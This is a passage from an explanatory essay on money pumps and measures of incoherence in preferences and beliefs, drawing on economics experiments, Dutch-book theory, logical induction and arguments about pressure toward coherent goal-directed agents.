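Lanier and colleagues use a simpler example with two goods, here called apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and the buyer gets one apple and two pears. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and the buyer gets two apples and one pear. Each basket costs $5 in the week the buyer gets it and would have cost $4 in the other week. The exploiter therefore collects $10 and spends $8, for a total money pump of $2.

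They prove that this sum equals two other quantities, both of which measure how far the buyer is from maximising a utility function. For the first, suppose the buyer is trying to maximise utility minus the money they spend, which economists call quasilinear utility. For any utility function, we can work out how much better the buyer could have done each week and add up the shortfalls. The smallest total that any utility function gives is the least wasted utility, measured in dollars.

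In the example, the waste is exactly $2 under one such function. Suppose the buyer values any basket at the lower of its prices in the two weeks. Both baskets are then worth $4 to them, but they paid $5 each time, so they were $1 worse off each week than if they had bought nothing. Buying nothing was the best they could do, because no basket is worth more than its price in either week. They therefore wasted $1 a week, or $2 in total.

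No other function can give a lower figure. In the first week, the buyer could have had the second basket for $1 less, so they wasted at least $1 plus the value of the second basket minus the value of the first. In the second week, they wasted at least $1 plus the value of the first basket minus the value of the second. The values cancel when we add these amounts, so the total is at least $2.

The general proof works in the same way. For any utility function, we can compare what the buyer bought each week with what the exploiter bought. Both bought the same baskets over the whole record, so the baskets' values cancel, and the buyer's waste must be at least the exploiter's profit. To show that some function makes the waste no larger, Lanier and colleagues look at the exploiter's purchases. The exploiter has already chosen the cheapest order, so nobody could profit by rearranging it. By an earlier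 theorem, some quasilinear utility function therefore explains these purchases perfectly. Under that function, the buyer's waste equals the exploiter's profit.

The other quantity is the least overpayment. Here the buyer has a single budget for the whole period and tries to maximize total utility across the weeks. The overpayment is how much less they could have spent to reach the same total, and we again choose the utility function that makes it smallest. In the example, the buyer paid $10 for baskets worth $8 in total. No basket is worth more than it costs, so $8 of value would have cost at least $8, and they overpaid by $2.

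The total is easy to compute, unlike the mean of the money pump index. Allen and Rehbeck had already shown that the least wasted utility is the solution to a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

### What a small total implies

If an exploiter could take very little from a buyer in this way, then the buyer comes very close to maximising some utility function. Suppose a buyer spends $5,000 over a hundred purchases and the total money pump is $20. Then, under some utility function, the purchases fell short of the best possible ones by an average of only 20 cents each. Such a buyer's preferences are only very mildly cyclic, at least over the recorded purchases.

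The theorem gives the least waste over all possible utility functions. The function that achieves this minimum may not be the buyer's real goal, so the waste by the buyer's own standards could be much larger. Suppose a buyer gets the same basket every week, whatever the prices, because they never look at anything else in the shop. An exploiter can't profit by changing the order of identical baskets, so the total money pump is zero. A utility function that puts enormous weight on getting exactly that basket explains the record perfectly, but the buyer might be far happier with a different one.

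The two are the same under certain conditions. Lanier and colleagues consider a buyer who maximises a quasilinear utility function but is mistaken about prices. If the prices the buyer has in mind follow the same long-run pattern as the real ones, the buyer's true utility function is among those that minimise the waste. With enough data, an observer can work out both the function and the true amount of waste.

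The buyer of apples and pears could be an example. Suppose the prices swap every week, and the buyer has the utility function described above but always relies on last week's prices. They will buy more of the expensive fruit because they think it is cheap. Their preferences are coherent, and they lose $1 a week only because their information is out of date.

When prices tend to drift back to their average, Lanier and colleagues can calculate how a buyer's loss grows as the buyer's price information gets older. They compare it with the loss of a buyer who gets the same mix of baskets but ignores prices. If half of any deviation from the average price persists from one month to the next, a buyer who uses last month's prices loses 50% as much as the buyer who ignores prices, and one who uses prices from three months ago loses 87.5% as much. A buyer who updates to current prices only half the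 time loses a third as much as the buyer who ignores prices. In this model, the average loss per purchase is never greater than that of the buyer who ignores prices, however inattentive the buyer is.

### Buyers who run short of money

The theorem depends on a dollar being worth the same to the buyer at every point in the record. Suppose a shopper has $1 to spend in a week when tins of soup cost $1, and buys one tin. The next week they get paid and have $4 to spend, but tins now cost $2, so they buy two. An exploiter could spend $4 on two tins in the first week and one in the second, and sell the three to the shopper for $5. The total money pump is $1, or 20% of what the shopper spent.

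But this shopper has done nothing inconsistent. They could not afford two tins in the first week, so their choices contain no cycle and satisfy GARP. They could have saved the dollar only by borrowing. The total money pump is therefore a stricter test than GARP, and a high total may just mean that the buyer was short of money at the wrong time. This matters less when purchases are small and regular, or when the buyer can borrow easily.

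A low total shows that little could have been taken from the buyer through the recorded purchases, but it doesn't limit what an exploiter could take by designing new offers. The exploiter in this theorem can use only purchases the buyer actually made, at prices that actually occurred, whereas the exploiters in the earlier sections design their own offers. Someone who would give up a good bottle of wine in forty unnoticeable steps might never face such a series of choices in an ordinary shop, so their record could look perfect.

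### What the exploiter needs to know

To collect the total money pump from a given record, the exploiter would need to know every price and purchase in advance. Lanier and colleagues show that over a long period the exploiter can do just as well knowing only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the buyer wants each basket, without knowing which baskets the buyer chooses at which prices.

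Suppose the two sets of fruit prices each occur half the time, in an unpredictable order, and the buyer wants each basket half the time. Each week, the exploiter buys the basket with more of the cheaper fruit for $4 and sells the buyer whichever basket the buyer wants at that week's prices. In the long run, the exploiter buys and sells equal numbers of each basket. If the buyer always wants the basket with more of the expensive fruit, they pay $5 a week and the exploiter makes $1. If the buyer picks a basket by tossing a coin, they pay $4.50 on average and the exploiter makes 50 cents. The exploiter follows the same plan in both cases, and even perfect foresight would not increase the average profit.

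This result holds only if the patterns of prices and purchases stay stable. The exploiter must also stock enough fruit for runs of weeks when the buyer keeps asking for the same basket, and the calculation leaves out the cost of storing it.

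## Incoherent beliefs whose cost is graded or finite

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles or gaps can still lose money for certain if its beliefs about probabilities are incoherent. Statisticians have measured this incoherence by comparing the sure loss with the size of the bets. Researchers who study reasoning with limited computing power have asked instead whether the total loss stays finite.

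### Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not, and values a bet that pays £1 at its credence times £1. It will pay an exploiter 60p for a bet on rain and 50p for a bet on no rain. The two bets cost £1.10 and exactly one of them will pay out £1, so the agent loses 10p whatever the weather. If its credences added up to less than 1, the exploiter would buy the bets from the agent instead of selling them.

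A set of bets like this is a Dutch book, the counterpart for credences of a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the term "incoherent" to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 applied it to credences that expose an agent to a Dutch book. The usual conclusion is that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability, which require the credences in rain and no rain to add up to 1.

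### Comparing the loss with the bets

With £100 bets the same agent would lose £10, although its credences would be no more incoherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the sure loss by a measure of the size of the bets in *Measures of incoherence*. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio an exploiter can reach by choosing the stakes.

They measure the size of a single bet by its stake, the most the agent can lose, or the most the exploiter can lose. These are £1, 60p and 40p for the bet on rain, and £1, 50p and 50p for the bet on no rain. They combine the two bets by either adding their sizes or taking the larger one, which gives six measures in total. Equal stakes give the highest rate on all six.

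| Size of a bet | Rate if we add the sizes | Rate if we take the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 10p ÷ £2 = 5% | 10p ÷ £1 = 10% |
| Most the agent can lose | 10p ÷ £1.10 = 9.1% | 10p ÷ 60p = 16.7% |
| Most the exploiter can lose | 10p ÷ 90p = 11.1% | 10p ÷ 50p = 20% |

A rate therefore means little unless we know how it was calculated. Some measures also give small mistakes the same rate as large ones. Suppose an agent pays 51p for a ticket that is certain to pay 50p. It loses 1p, which is the most it can lose, so its rate on the second measure is 100%. If it paid 99p, the rate would still be 100%. Dividing the loss by a fixed £1 stake gives 1% and 49%, which fits better with the idea that the second mistake is much worse.

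Schervish and colleagues also apply their measures to ordinary statistics. Suppose a statistician has to decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this amounts to starting with a probability for 0 of about 76% in one experiment and about 67% in another whose measurements are half as precise. The highest rate of incoherence from these two tests is 8.3%, where the rate is the guaranteed loss divided by the sum of the most the statistician can lose on each bet. The weather agent, with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, has a rate of 9.1% on the same measure, so a common scientific practice can be almost as incoherent.

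### Moving part of the way to coherence

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that an agent that cannot be fully coherent should still move closer to coherence when it can. According to Konek's summary of Staffel's reason in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, any incoherent credences can be moved toward coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and less exploitable by a Dutch book.

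In the weather example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45. If the agent moves halfway there, to 0.575 and 0.475, its sure loss on £1 bets falls from 10p to 5p. We can measure the agent's inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 or 0) and adding the squares. The total falls from 0.41 to about 0.406 if it rains, and from 0.61 to about 0.606 if it doesn't. The agent becomes slightly more accurate in either case, without learning anything about the weather.

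The direction of the step matters, because credences of 0.75 and 0.3 would also halve the sure loss but would raise the agent's inaccuracy to about 1.05 if it stayed dry. An agent that tried only to lose less to exploiters could therefore end up with less accurate beliefs. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small adjustment before it shows that less incoherent credences are better at guiding action.

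Boris Babic, a decision theorist, objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, because what an agent happens to learn can greatly change its sure loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that there will be a storm warning, 0.06 that there will be a warning and rain, and 0.05 that there will be a warning and no rain. The last two should add up to 0.1 but total 0.11, so an exploiter can take 1p for certain using £1 bets. If there is a warning, the agent may update its credences by dividing the last two by 0.1. It then has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and the sure loss rises to 10p.

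The agent could have become coherent by dividing by 0.11 instead. A coherent agent would get the same answer from both calculations. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) notes that the standard updating rule is not defined for incoherent credences, and proposes a condition on updating plans that applies to both coherent and incoherent agents.

### A market in mathematical claims

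Sometimes an agent cannot tell which credence would be coherent. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from mathematics alone, so probability theory requires an agent to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that has not calculated the digit doesn't know whether its credence should be 1 or 0. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, suggest using rates of incoherence as a guide in such cases. Garrabrant and colleagues instead ask whether anyone could make unlimited money from the agent.

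"Logical Induction" treats the agent's credences as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy and sell shares at its own prices. Each day the agent may change its prices, and a slow process of deduction may prove more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

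On any day, the theorems proved so far rule out some combinations of true and false claims. We can value the trader's cash and shares under each combination that remains. The trader exploits the agent if these values never fall below some fixed amount but grow without bound over time. An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

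An agent that always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents violates the criterion. Suppose a trader buys one share a day and a proof appears on day 10. The trader has never had more than about $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents a day for as long as the agent keeps that price.

### Losses the criterion permits

If the agent raised its price to $1 after 1,000 days, that trader would have made $500 and could make no more. The criterion permits this loss, and would permit a loss of $500 million if the trader had bought a million shares a day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A logical inductor could therefore price every claim at zero on day 23, and sell shares in 1 + 1 = 2 for nothing.

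A logical inductor may also be plainly incoherent at first. In one example, on day 17, the agent has not yet learned how "and" applies to two particular claims. It prices the second claim at 1 cent, but prices "both claims are true" at 12 cents. An exploiter can sell the agent a share in the pair for 12 cents and buy a share in the second claim for 1 cent. If the pair pays out, so does the second claim, so the exploiter is sure to keep at least 11 cents. This is slightly worse than the weather agent's loss of 10p on £1 bets.

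### Losses it rules out

The criterion forbids even a tiny loss if an efficient trader can repeat it forever at limited risk. It therefore forbids losing 1 cent a day. It also forbids losing 1 cent on the first day, half a cent on the second, a third of a cent on the third and so on, because the total eventually exceeds any limit, even though the agent would lose only about 14 cents in the first million days, or more than 2,700 years. The criterion does permit a single loss of $1 million.

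This guarantees coherence in the long run. If the price of a claim kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the price of every claim must settle. Suppose two claims cannot both be true, but their prices settle at a total that is 5 cents more than the price of "one or the other is true". A trader could then sell a share in each claim, buy a share in the combined claim and gain 5 cents a day. The prices must therefore converge to values that obey the laws of probability.

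A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. For large enough n, a logical inductor prices the claim that the program does so on input n near $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If it kept underpricing these claims, a trader could keep making money by buying one share, waiting for the claim to be proved, and repeating.

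### Choices that are good enough on average

Logical inductors have beliefs but do not make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces one decision after another, estimates the reward it will get each time, and learns from the actual reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

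The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. An agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it keeps collecting evidence that the hypothesis is unreliable.

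Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can always easily identify an option that pays at least some known amount, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. For example, if the agent can keep 50p in every round by refusing to trade, it will average at least 50p per round in the long run.

This guarantee concerns the average, and the agent's total loss may still be infinite. Suppose that in every round the agent can keep 50p or accept an offer that leaves it with 40p. One hypothesis always recommends the offer and promises 90p. The agent cannot earn more than 50p a round, so its estimates cannot stay as high as 90p, and the hypothesis will keep promising more than the agent expects. Each test adds 50p to the evidence against the hypothesis and costs the agent 10p. The evidence must grow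 without limit, so the agent must run infinitely many tests, and its total loss also grows without limit.

However, the tests can become rarer. If the agent tests this hypothesis in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will have lost £100 after a million rounds, or a hundredth of a penny per round. Its exploitability per round shrinks towards zero while its total exploitability keeps growing.

The theory also covers only myopic choice, so an agent could satisfy its criterion and still accept a good offer that leads to a series of bad ones. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

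### How large a finite loss can be

Every agent has lost only a finite amount after ten years, whether or not it satisfies the logical induction criterion, so its past losses can't show that its total loss will stay finite. To show that, we would have to know how the agent sets its prices. We would also need a numerical bound on the total loss to say anything useful about its size.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm for which we can calculate a bound on losses. It combines all efficiently computable traders into a single firm, with trader number k joining on day k. On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the firm's trades gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain is therefore less than $1.

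But a single trader can gain much more than that, because the firm scales down each trader's trades. Trader k, with a budget of b dollars, has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and the other traders' weighted losses come to at most $2, so this trader can gain up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars after joining. The limit is $12 for the first trader with a budget of $1, and about $3.2 billion for the twentieth trader with a budget of $10. These are upper limits, and the actual losses may be far smaller.

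We also can't calculate in general how long the agent will take to learn. Suppose we could compute deadlines by which the price of any provable claim would come within 10 cents of $1, within 1 cent and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of an unprovable claim would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given claim is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, but logicians have shown that no general method can do this. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for particular tasks.

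The protection also covers only traders within the chosen computing limits. Someone with enough computing power to calculate remote digits of pi could keep winning bets on them against an agent that can only treat them as random. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result, that except in trivial cases an agent cannot meet their criterion with the same limit on computing time as the hypotheses it considers.

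Finally, the criterion sets no limit on how much money the agent can lose while it learns. Suppose the agent that prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents for 1,000 days starts with only $100. If it sells one share a day and pays out $1 on each, it loses 50 cents a day and runs out of money after 200 days.

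## Whether anyone can collect the loss

The sums calculated so far are what an exploiter could take from an agent. To take them, he has to find the agent, learn which trades it will accept, obtain the goods and keep the agent trading. To make a profit, he also has to take more than this costs him.

### What an exploiter needs

The agent in the running example will pay up to 1p to swap A for C, 2p to swap C for B and 3p to swap B for A. The exploiter must know which way the cycle runs, because the agent would have to receive 6p to go round it in reverse. He must also know roughly how much to ask, because if he asks 3p for the second swap, the agent will refuse and keep C. Lanier and colleagues showed that over a long period an exploiter needs to know only how often each set of prices and each basket comes up, but he still has to collect those figures.

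The exploiter also needs a B and a C in stock. This cost the dean in the 1955 example nothing, because his stock was a pair of contracts. But if B and C are paintings worth £500 each, and the exploiter borrows the £1,000 at 5% a year, he pays £50 a year. He gains just under 6p a lap, so he needs more than 800 laps a year to cover the interest.

The exploiter's time also has a cost. Suppose a lap takes him one minute and he could earn £12 an hour doing something else. Each lap brings in 6p but costs him 20p in lost earnings, so he ends up 14p worse off and would do better to leave the agent alone. If the agent's prices were in pounds instead of pence, the same minute would bring in nearly £6, and the pump would be well worth running.

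A computer program could make the offers more cheaply. Suppose it costs 1p a lap to run, but the exploiter must first spend £20 finding an agent with a suitable cycle and working out its prices. He then clears 5p a lap and breaks even after 400 laps. If the agent notices after ten laps, the exploiter has recovered only 50p. But if ten thousand agents share the same flaw, as copies of one program might, he spends the £20 once and clears £500 from a single lap with each.

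The agent's own trading costs also reduce the exploiter's profit. If every swap causes the agent 2p worth of trouble, it will make the first swap only if someone pays it 1p, the second only if it is free, and the third for at most 1p, so the exploiter gains nothing overall from the lap. In general, his profit per lap is at most the 6p minus the trading costs on both sides. An agent whose cycles are all worth less than those costs is safe from exploiters even though its preferences are incoherent.

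Finally, the agent has to be willing to deal with the exploiter. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that people usually meet open money pumping only in confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves from these more by following simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who make offers on the doorstep or by email, than by having consistent preferences.

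### When exploiters compete

If the pump is profitable, rival exploiters can undercut each other. When one charges just under 6p a lap, another can offer the same swaps for 5p, and a third can then offer them for 4p. As long as the agent takes the cheapest offer, the price keeps falling until it only just covers the cost of the trades. If trading costs nothing, the price falls to zero and the agent loses no money.

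Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a result of this kind for a whole economy. They allow consumers to have unusual preferences and to be wrong about their own future behaviour. For example, a consumer might plan every month to start saving the next month and never do it. They assume that the market is competitive, so no trader can dictate prices, and that preferences are time-separable, which means roughly that what a person consumes in one period doesn't change how they value consumption in another. When supply and demand balance in such an economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own.

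Market prices help explain why. If C sells for £1 more than A, an agent who swaps A for C pays £1 and gets it back by the time they return to A. The prices of the swaps round a loop always add up to zero, however much the agent would have been willing to pay. An exploiter can't charge more, because the agent can trade with somebody else at the market price. The same applies to trades over time, since someone who buys a savings bond and then changes their mind can sell it at its market price. Laibson and Yariv mainly discuss people whose preferences change over time, but this reasoning also applies to an agent whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment.

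Trading costs weaken the protection. Suppose a broker charges £2 to buy the bond and £2 to sell it. Someone who knows they will want the money back next month won't buy it, but someone who wrongly expects to keep it will buy it, sell it and lose £4. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, conclude that when trading is costly, sure losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

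In a case like this, the agent can lose money without anyone making a profit. If a lap costs 1p to run, competition brings the price down to 1p. A myopic agent with £60 can then make 6,000 laps, spending all its money on moving goods around. Competition has reduced its exploitability per lap from 6p to 1p, but its total loss could be the same if it never notices and its preferences never change.

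A consumer who avoids sure losses may still do badly in other ways. The person who never starts saving can reach old age with no savings, despite never having traded at an unfair price. Laibson and Yariv find that unusual preferences lead to different outcomes in the economy as a whole, but they point out that the absence of sure losses doesn't distinguish these consumers from standard ones. So if an agent has traded in a competitive market for years without anyone pumping it, we can't infer that its preferences are coherent.

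Laibson and Yariv acknowledge that the result fails when there is only one seller. The dean in the 1955 example was the only seller, since nobody else could offer the candidate those three contracts. A second university with the same posts to fill might have let the candidate move between ranks without paying a bribe.

If only one exploiter knows about the agent's flaw, he may have a similar advantage, because his rivals don't know which offers to undercut. The advantage is smaller if the goods have public prices. A shop that sells A, B and C to everyone at fixed prices limits what the exploiter can charge, even if the shopkeeper has never heard of the agent. Private knowledge is most valuable for goods without a public price, such as a job, a favour or a bet designed for that agent.

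### Losing money in a market

Markets don't protect people from every kind of mistake. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who look at one previous buyer of a lottery ticket and buy one themselves if that buyer did well. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and pays £1.01 half the time and nothing otherwise. Half of the potential buyers will look at a winner and buy a ticket, losing 49.5p each on average. The seller therefore makes about 25p per potential buyer, including those who don't buy.

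Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can work through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv. A buyer who judges a lottery by a single case loses on average, but may win on any given occasion. The buyer is also mistaken about the odds, which doesn't require a preference cycle.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which roughly means taking available gains. They show that an agent can meet both requirements while its behaviour satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions.

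The agent that goes round its cycle for free but never pays to trade suggests how this is possible. Nobody can profit from it, and it misses no gains as long as it never turns down free money. Cubitt and Sugden need two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking of options and the sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom. Under this principle, whatever two gambles share should not affect the choice between them.

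### Pumping real people

A few researchers have run money pumps on people who show a preference reversal, an inconsistency that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a larger prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews three decades of research on the effect.

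In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein talked a student through a money pump. The safe bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The long shot gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. On average, the bets are worth about 386 and 385 points. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but his most recent prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot.

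He agreed to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 401. This left him with neither bet and 149 fewer points. He noticed the loss before the round was over and asked how many times they were going to do it. But he still preferred the safe bet, and he didn't think the long shot was worth less than 400. He said cutting the long shot's price to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational".

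Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran the money pump with real money. In Braga's account, each person chose between the bets in six pairs, then priced all twelve, and later repeated both tasks. The researchers told only one group that the experimenter could make any trades with them that fitted their decisions. After each set of answers, he took each person in that group once round the cycle for every pair on which they had reversed. Someone who chose a safe bet priced at $3 over a long shot priced at $5 lost $2 from a starting stake of $7. Another group did the same tasks without being open to these trades.

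| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, pumped group | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average price difference, pumped group | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Reversals per person, other group | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average price difference, other group | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Multiplying the averages gives a loss of about $7.90 per person in the pumped group's first run and about $2.80 in its second, a fall of nearly two thirds. In the other group, the amount available to an exploiter also fell, by more than a third, so practice alone may account for part of the improvement. People who had been through the pump still reversed on an average of 1.60 pairs out of six, almost as many as those who hadn't.

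Some of the prices were the lowest a person would accept to sell a bet, which can be more than they would pay to buy it. An exploiter who makes people buy at their selling price may be forcing a trade on them. Berg and colleagues therefore used another pricing method for some participants, and Braga reports that the results were basically the same.

The difference can still be large. In a later experiment by Loomes and colleagues, people at first wanted £5.39 on average to sell a long shot, but would pay only £3.93 to buy it. They wanted £3.49 to sell the safe bet. Someone with these prices who preferred the safe bet would lose £1.90 per cycle if they had to buy the long shot at their selling price, but only 44p if they could refuse to pay more than their buying price.

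### How quickly people stop

Chu and Chu (1990) made the money pump more obvious to participants. According to Braga, 83 people considered one pair of bets at a time, stating which bet they preferred and a fair price for each. They knew they would have to make any trades their answers implied. If their answers were inconsistent, they went through the cycle of trades once for real money and then answered again about the same pair. They repeated this until their answers were consistent.

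On the first pair, 29 of the 83 people reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 laps. Five of those 29 reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Of the 54 who were consistent on the first pair, 11 reversed on the second, and one of those 11 reversed again on the third. Of the 43 who were consistent on the first two pairs, six reversed on the third. In all, 46 people lost money at some point, but the number who reversed fell from 29 on the first pair to 16 on the second and 7 on the third.

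These people had learned to avoid reversals on other pairs too. Of the 40 who had already lost money on an earlier pair, only one reversed on the third, compared with six of the 43 who had not. But Braga points out that nobody in this experiment had any chance of playing the bets, so their preferences between them didn't matter. A person could avoid further losses by giving consistent answers, whether or not they were true.

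Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carries over to choices where no one can take the person's money, even hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot. According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry and Shogren found in 2007 that explaining money pumps with made-up examples also works, without any real losses. They also found that the lesson tends to lower people's prices for other gambles with a small chance of winning.

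An earlier experiment helps explain why people change the price and keep the choice. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked at 620 cases in which someone had chosen the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, with a fixed sum of money falling between the two prices. They also had people choose directly between each bet and that sum. Braga reports that only 10% of the cases contained a cycle of choices. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, since they took the sum over it despite pricing it higher. In the rest, they had underpriced the safe bet or done both.

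An exploiter can therefore profit from most of these reversals if he asks people to name a price and holds them to it. But if he offers a straight choice between the long shot and the money, nine out of ten of these people will choose in a way that leaves no cycle to exploit.

Some reversals may be one-off mistakes. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and argue that when people have a real incentive to state their true prices, a model of stable preferences with random errors fits the data as well as any model could. An exploiter can profit from a random error if he acts on it at once, but he can't count on the person making it again when he repeats the trades.

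### Markets where nobody runs a pump

Most people never meet an exploiter who combines all their answers, so it matters whether ordinary trading also makes them consistent. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. The results for preference reversals are mixed.

Cox and Grether (1996) had people sell each bet five times in a row in an auction where the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price. Braga reports that in the version with real money, 75% of those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher at first, and 28% did by the fifth auction. But among those who chose the long shot, the share with the opposite inconsistency, pricing the safe bet higher, rose from 8% to 33%.

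Loomes and colleagues suspected that people in such auctions move their prices towards the last market price. People's prices for the long shot vary widely, so the second-lowest can be very low. Moving towards it would make reversals less common without making anyone's preferences more consistent. In their own experiment, 175 people traded in groups of five or seven, with the group's median price as the market price. The safe bet gave an 81% chance of £4 and the long shot a 19% chance of £18. Each auction ran six times, and at the end people chose between the two bets.

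Trading experience reduced the difference between selling and buying prices, which for the long shot fell from an average of £1.46 to 53p. But it didn't reduce the number of reversals. Loomes and colleagues compared people's final choices with their selling prices and counted 59 inconsistent people in the first round and 61 in the sixth. With buying prices, the counts were 49 and 53. Among those inconsistent on selling prices, the number who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher fell only from 49 to 42.

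Their account of how markets correct mistakes helps to explain this. A person who thinks a bet is worth £3 but bids £5 will lose money if the price turns out to be £4, and may bid less next time. If the price is £2.50, the same bid costs them nothing, so they have no reason to change it. An ordinary auction also doesn't penalise someone for pricing a long shot above a safe bet but choosing the safe bet. They lose money only if somebody sells them the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet and buys the safe bet back for less.

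## Whether small losses push an agent toward full coherence

Losses push an agent toward coherence only if the agent, or somebody responsible for it, would save more by changing its preferences than the change costs.

### When a repair pays for itself

A repair is worth making if the loss per encounter, multiplied by the expected number of encounters, exceeds the cost of the repair. Suppose an agent loses 3p in one in every 1,000 trades. Over a million trades it loses 3p 1,000 times, or £30 in total, so it is worth spending up to £30 to remove the flaw. Over 10,000 trades it loses only 30p, which at £12 an hour would pay for a minute and a half of someone's time.

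An agent can also make a partial repair, but each further step saves less. The agent that can value objects only to within 50p, and tosses a coin when two objects are closer than that, loses an average of 12.5p on each toss. If the differences in value it meets are spread evenly between nothing and £5, one choice in ten is that close, so it loses an average of 1.25p per choice. If it halves its margin of error to 25p, it tosses a coin half as often and loses half as much on each toss, so its average loss per choice falls to a quarter.

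| Margin of error | Average loss per choice | Saving from halving the margin | Choices needed to recover £2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 1.25p | 0.94p | About 210 |
| 25p | 0.31p | 0.23p | About 850 |
| 12.5p | 0.08p | 0.06p | About 3,400 |

If halving the margin costs £2 each time, each halving needs four times as many choices as the one before to pay for itself. An agent that expects to make a million choices should halve its margin seven times, to about 0.4p. It will still lose about 76p in total, but it should stop there because an eighth halving would cost £2 and save only 57p.

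Pressure from exploiters can disappear even sooner, once they would earn less from the flaw than trading costs them. The agent may still waste money on its own.

Scale, by contrast, strengthens the push toward coherence. If ten thousand copies of a program share the 3p flaw and each makes a million trades, they lose £300,000 between them, and one correction to the program could prevent the whole loss. Cheap self-modification has a similar effect. If each halving cost 2p instead of £2, the agent with a million choices ahead of it would make ten halvings instead of seven, but it would still keep a margin of about a twentieth of a penny.

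### Where the pressure comes from

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways possible losses could change an agent. The agent may have a reason to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may have a reason to make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete it.

Grace's main example is a program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes they cannot attend. Grace supposes that the program wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison. It gives up a dollar a week for nothing and would prefer to keep it, so it has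 a reason to change. The user and the programmers have the same reason to change it, which grows stronger as more people use the program.

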